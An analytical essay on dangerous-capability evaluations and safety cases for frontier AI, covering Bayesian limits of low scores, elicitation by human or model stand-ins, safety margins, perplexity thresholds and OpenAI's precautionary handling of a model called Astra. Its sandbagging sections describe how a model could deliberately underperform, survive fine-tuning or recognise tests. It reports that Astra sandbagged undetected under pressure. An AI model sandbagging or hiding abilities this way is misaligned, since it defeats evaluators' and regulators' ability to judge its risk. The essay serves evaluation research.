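Developers often want to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call this an inability argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It is a common way to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The evidence is normally a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

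A dangerous-capability score is a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model writes a working exploit without having seen the answer, it can write one, even if it fails later. But a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer run, so a low score doesn't establish the upper bound on ability that a claim of safety needs.

If a model fails all 50 of its attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5.8%. This upper bound applies only to tasks from the same pool, run under the same protocol.

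### How much a failure should change the estimate

A failed test can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, depending on how likely the test was to find it. Suppose evaluators have 1,000 models like the one they are testing, and 300 have the ability. If testing finds the ability 90% of the time, it will miss 30 of the 300. The 700 models without the ability also fail, so 30 of the 730 models that fail have it, or about 4%. If testing finds the ability only half the time, 150 of the 850 models that fail have it, or about 18%. If no method could find it, all 1,000 models fail, and the chance that a failing model has the ability stays at 30%.

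In general, if p is the chance before testing that the model has the ability, and d is the chance that testing would find it, then

chance after a failure = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance that testing finds the ability | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 2% |

What a low score shows depends heavily on how likely the ability seemed before the test. For a model that does well on related tasks, a starting estimate of 70% might be reasonable, and a low score on even a good test would then leave a 19% chance that the model has the ability.

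More testing helps if the new tests fail for different reasons. If two independent tests would each detect the ability half the time, and neither does, the estimate falls from 30% to about 10%. But if the model hides the ability from every prompt, a second round of prompting would miss it for the same reason as the first, and the estimate should stay near 18%. Evaluators may therefore learn more from one attempt to fine-tune the model than from another hundred prompts.

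The detection rate is the hardest number to get. Evaluators can estimate it by testing their methods on models with planted abilities, but a few such models give only a rough estimate. If a team finds the hidden ability in nine of ten models, a 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If the team initially sees a 30% chance that a new model has the ability, failing to find it could lower that chance to 16% at the bottom of the interval or 0.1% at the top.

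Practice models may also differ from a model that came to underperform by itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that nobody can plant and recover an ability they don't know how to bring out. Redwood still thinks a few varied practice models would be fairly strong evidence, because there are theoretical reasons to expect training to remove underperformance whatever its cause.

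### Standing in for the people who might misuse a model

Redwood Research argues that evaluators can put an upper bound on danger if they limit what the bound covers. They replace a person or model they distrust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in can't cause the harm in a given setting, the original shouldn't be able to either.

In the first version, which Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the attackers. Suppose a company is worried about lone terrorists using its chat service, and hires 100 full-time contractors to try to get dangerous help from the model. The team is probably larger and more skilled than the pool of likely attackers, so if the testers fail, the attackers should too.

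This reasoning assumes that testers have at least as much skill, time and access to the model as attackers do, and that circumstances stay the same after the test.

Barnett and Thiergart stress the first premise when they say that evaluators must outdo attackers. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, and outsiders can't easily tell how good a state's experts are because the information is classified. However, a state may have little use for a model weaker than its own experts. The problem is more serious when a model exceeds human skill or makes attacks cheap enough to run in large numbers.

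A large number of users can also make up for their lack of skill. A hundred contractors working for a month put in about 16,000 hours, while 10,000 curious users spending two hours each put in 20,000. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team can find everything internet users will find after release, so developers have to allow for this when they set their thresholds. Redwood Research agrees that no team can match the whole research community, but replies that lone attackers mostly rely on published methods, which the testers can read too.

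That reply works only if testers rerun their tests whenever someone publishes a better method, and even then attackers may use the method before the new results are in. The developer can respond by tightening its safeguards or withdrawing the model, but only if it has kept the weights on its own servers rather than releasing them.

The developer of an open-weight model can try to estimate the worst case by acting as the attacker before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it reported that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High level. This test gives a result closer to an upper bound than any amount of prompting would, because an attacker with less data, computing power and expertise would probably get a weaker result. But it covered only the training methods that OpenAI had in 2025, and people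 can apply later methods to the same weights indefinitely.

### Standing in for a model that behaves differently in use

The second kind of stand-in replaces the model, an approach Redwood Research calls generalization-bounding elicitation. Something in real use could bring out behaviour that the test didn't. For example, a model might fail hacking tasks that look like tests but succeed against real targets. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the original would in real use.

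Evaluators could simply prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. To treat its score as an upper bound on the model's ability, they must assume that they have thought of every way the model might underperform, that the training removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. A reluctance to cause harm would probably show up in many training tasks, so training should remove it. But sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, might be confined to a few important tests that the training didn't cover, so it could remain.

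Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging:

1. It can't come up with the strategy.
2. Its scores fit the trend from earlier models.
3. It does worse on harder tasks, as one would expect.

Redwood Research judged that models at the time were barely capable of the reasoning needed to sandbag. That is no longer a safe assumption, since Astra has sandbagged undetected when testers pushed it to. The other two kinds of evidence depend on knowing what score to expect. People have a rough idea of how well a model should write code, but nobody knows how well it should be able to alter its internal activity to fool a probe.

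The alternative is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. The bound this gives also depends on three premises, any of which could be false.

Using training on demonstrations to correct deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, assumes that a model which would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose evaluators have ten tasks and put five in each set. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training can't correct it. Putting similar tasks in both sets solves this problem but may teach the model the skill being tested. The model might also recognise that somebody else wrote the demonstrations, imitate them faithfully in training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

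The second premise is that underperforming lowers the model's reward. It won't if graders can't tell the model's best work from its second best, or if the people writing demonstrations are less capable than the model. People can partly compensate by spending a week on an answer that the model produces in five minutes. But human methods may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to work like people could make them worse.

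Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples, because "don't sandbag" is a simple lesson, and experiments with planted abilities mostly support this. But if a model sandbags on one task in a thousand, correcting it barely changes the average result, so the training may not remove the sandbagging. This is a serious problem if success on that one task would be a catastrophe. In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying strategies that would work, although a person who suspects this can tell it which ones to try.

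The bound is therefore most convincing for skills that people already have and can demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't write training examples of an attack that hasn't been invented. They are especially doubtful about the bound for AI systems acting on their own goals, because those systems might use their abilities better than any evaluator could. For misuse, evaluators only have to find what human attackers could find.

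### Why test at all

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on ability, but they still consider evaluations valuable. When a test demonstrates an ability, the developer learns the minimum its safeguards must handle. Governments and companies can also use the result as a shared fact to act on, and the public can learn from it what is coming. Barnett and Thiergart think a test result can indicate the latest point at which someone must act, though waiting for that result may be too late.

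They also say that failing to find an ability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own". The detection calculation supports this, because a failure means little until evaluators know how often their methods succeed. For ordinary misuse, it also suggests a more hopeful conclusion than theirs, which is that a team with a well-tested detection rate can greatly lower its estimate of the risk, though not to zero.

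### Thresholds and safety margins

To connect a threshold defined in words, such as OpenAI's Critical level, to a test, a developer needs a cutoff score at which it treats the threshold as possibly reached. OpenAI sets these cutoffs in advance for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds".

"The model scored above the cutoff" is an ordinal claim, but it requires the model's score and the cutoff to be based on the same protocol. If a developer set a 60% cutoff for single attempts, a best-of-five score of 65% doesn't show that the model has crossed it.

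Stelling and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. This is sensible, but a margin says more than a cutoff does. Suppose a company believes a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% and promises a "20% safety margin". The promise could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "20% safety margin" | The company acts at |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points below 60% | 40% |
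| A success rate one fifth lower | 48% |
| A failure rate one fifth higher | 52% |

Once the company has chosen a second cutoff, say 48%, applying it again requires only that higher scores mean greater ability. The type of scale matters when the company claims that its margin is big enough, or as big as the margin on another test. To say that a 12-point margin gives the same protection everywhere on the scale, the company has to assume that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. To state the margin as a fraction of the cutoff, it also has to assume that a score of zero means no ability.

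Engineers can rate a bridge for half the load that would break it, because load has a true zero and they can measure how much the strength of bridges varies. Evaluators can similarly justify a safety margin by measuring what it has to cover. Suppose better elicitation has raised scores on a test by up to 15 points after the first evaluation, random variation adds up to 5, and a model in training can gain 10 points between tests. A company that considers a score of 60% dangerous would then act at 30%, which leaves a margin of 30 points to cover all three. This is cautious, since the three worst cases will rarely coincide. The evidence for the margin should come from models that score near the cutoff, because gains may be larger or smaller elsewhere on the scale.

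Barnett and Thiergart describe how safety frameworks rely on precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly included a buffer between the two, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on one implicitly. The buffer fails if the gap between precursor and danger is smaller than the progress made between two tests, or if a single improvement, such as a better scaffold, produces both abilities at once.

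*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, treats the four levels in OpenAI's original framework as a scale from 0.0, for no danger, to 4.0, for Critical. A decimal can usefully express a hunch that a model is close to the next level. But the levels are ordinal, so a score of 2.0 does not mean a model is half as dangerous as one at 4.0.

### A threshold based on prediction

A newer proposal uses a more exact number. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. If a model's average loss is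 b bits per token, its perplexity is 2ᵇ.

A difference in perplexity has the same problem as a difference in percentage scores on a hacking test, even though perplexity looks more like a physical measurement. A drop in perplexity from 10 to 8 is a 20% reduction, but the same improvement in prediction measured in bits is a drop from 3.32 to 3, or about 10%. Neither percentage shows how much more dangerous the model has become.

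Even a comparison between two models can mislead if their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 3,000 bits. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 750 longer ones, the first model's loss is 3 bits per token, for a perplexity of 8, and the second's is 4 bits per token, for a perplexity of 16. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a text and measuring bits per character.

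InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is more serious for safety. Such techniques could make a model much better at planning attacks without changing its perplexity, and a limit on perplexity alone would miss the improvement.

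### What the rules require of evaluators

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should approximate what the assumed attacker could get out of a model. They should use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They should also match the access attackers will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the result of any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and repeats evaluations as methods improve. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of the tests is to get an upper bound.

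The objection identifies a real gap in OpenAI's framework. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. That conclusion requires an upper bound on the model's ability, but a test score gives only a lower bound, and the framework doesn't say how much to add to the score to get an upper bound. The group can also ask for "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, which would make testers less likely to miss an ability.

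Under the framework, evaluators can either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score without it. The second option is useful when detection is uncertain, but someone still has to estimate that score.

Other companies' rules are often vague about what would count as enough. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These percentages depend on the researchers' chosen weights and measure what companies promised in writing, not how well they test.

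The wording of developers' safety frameworks matters more now that laws refer to these frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator could check whether a developer kept a promise to fine-tune a model on a stated budget before release, but would struggle to enforce a promise to test "as appropriate".

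Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

### Acting on Astra before the result was settled

That same month, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra while its tests were still running. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

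OpenAI paused work that did not meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework is stricter about a confirmed Critical model, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore acted on the early results without treating them as final.

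Under the usual rule, a developer adds safeguards once tests demonstrate the ability. Under "cannot rule out," OpenAI added them because its tests could no longer support the claim that the ability was absent. This is reasonable when a missed danger does much more harm than a needless precaution. If leaving a dangerous model unguarded is 10 times as bad as guarding a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 18% chance left by the weaker test in the earlier example would justify safeguards, while the 4% left by the better test would not. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the 4% chance would justify safeguards too.

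A developer can't apply the phrase literally, however, because no test can rule out an ability. A developer that did would have to treat every model as Critical, which would make the category useless. OpenAI avoided this by citing a positive reason for concern, Astra's strong performance so far. It didn't publish the score or probability that triggered the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it would treat the next model the same way.

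OpenAI settled the question 25 days later, after Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system in the expert-led tests. A lower bound on Astra's ability was enough, because demonstrating a dangerous ability is sufficient to show that a model has it. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have faced the harder question of whether the experts had tried hard enough. The precaution was justified in this case, but one case doesn't show how often such early warnings would be false alarms.

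### What a report should state

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards full safety cases, of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants, as a goal to work towards. When such a document relies on a low score, readers need at least the following:

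1. The harm, the people or systems that might cause it, and the access and budget they are assumed to have.
2. The exact version of the model that the evaluators tested, and how it differs from the one in use.
3. The full protocol, including the methods that failed and whether the score was still rising with the token budget.
4. The evaluators' detection rate on models with planted abilities, and how closely those models resemble this one.
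5. The cutoff, when the developer chose it, and the reason for the size of any margin.
6. The date or event that will trigger a new test.

For example, a report might say that 12 specialists spent six weeks and $200,000 trying to get a model to attack hardened browsers, and that they could fine-tune it. The model's score stopped rising at 40 million tokens per attempt. It completed 2 of 50 tasks, below the cutoff of 10 that the company had set before testing began. The same specialists had found a hidden ability in nine of ten practice models. The company will repeat the test in four months, or sooner if someone publishes a better scaffold.

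A reader could reasonably conclude that a small criminal group with less money and expertise than the testers is unlikely to get such attacks from the model before the next test. Testers would need a larger team and budget to support the same conclusion about a state. If the model recognises tests and holds back, they would need practice models that do the same.
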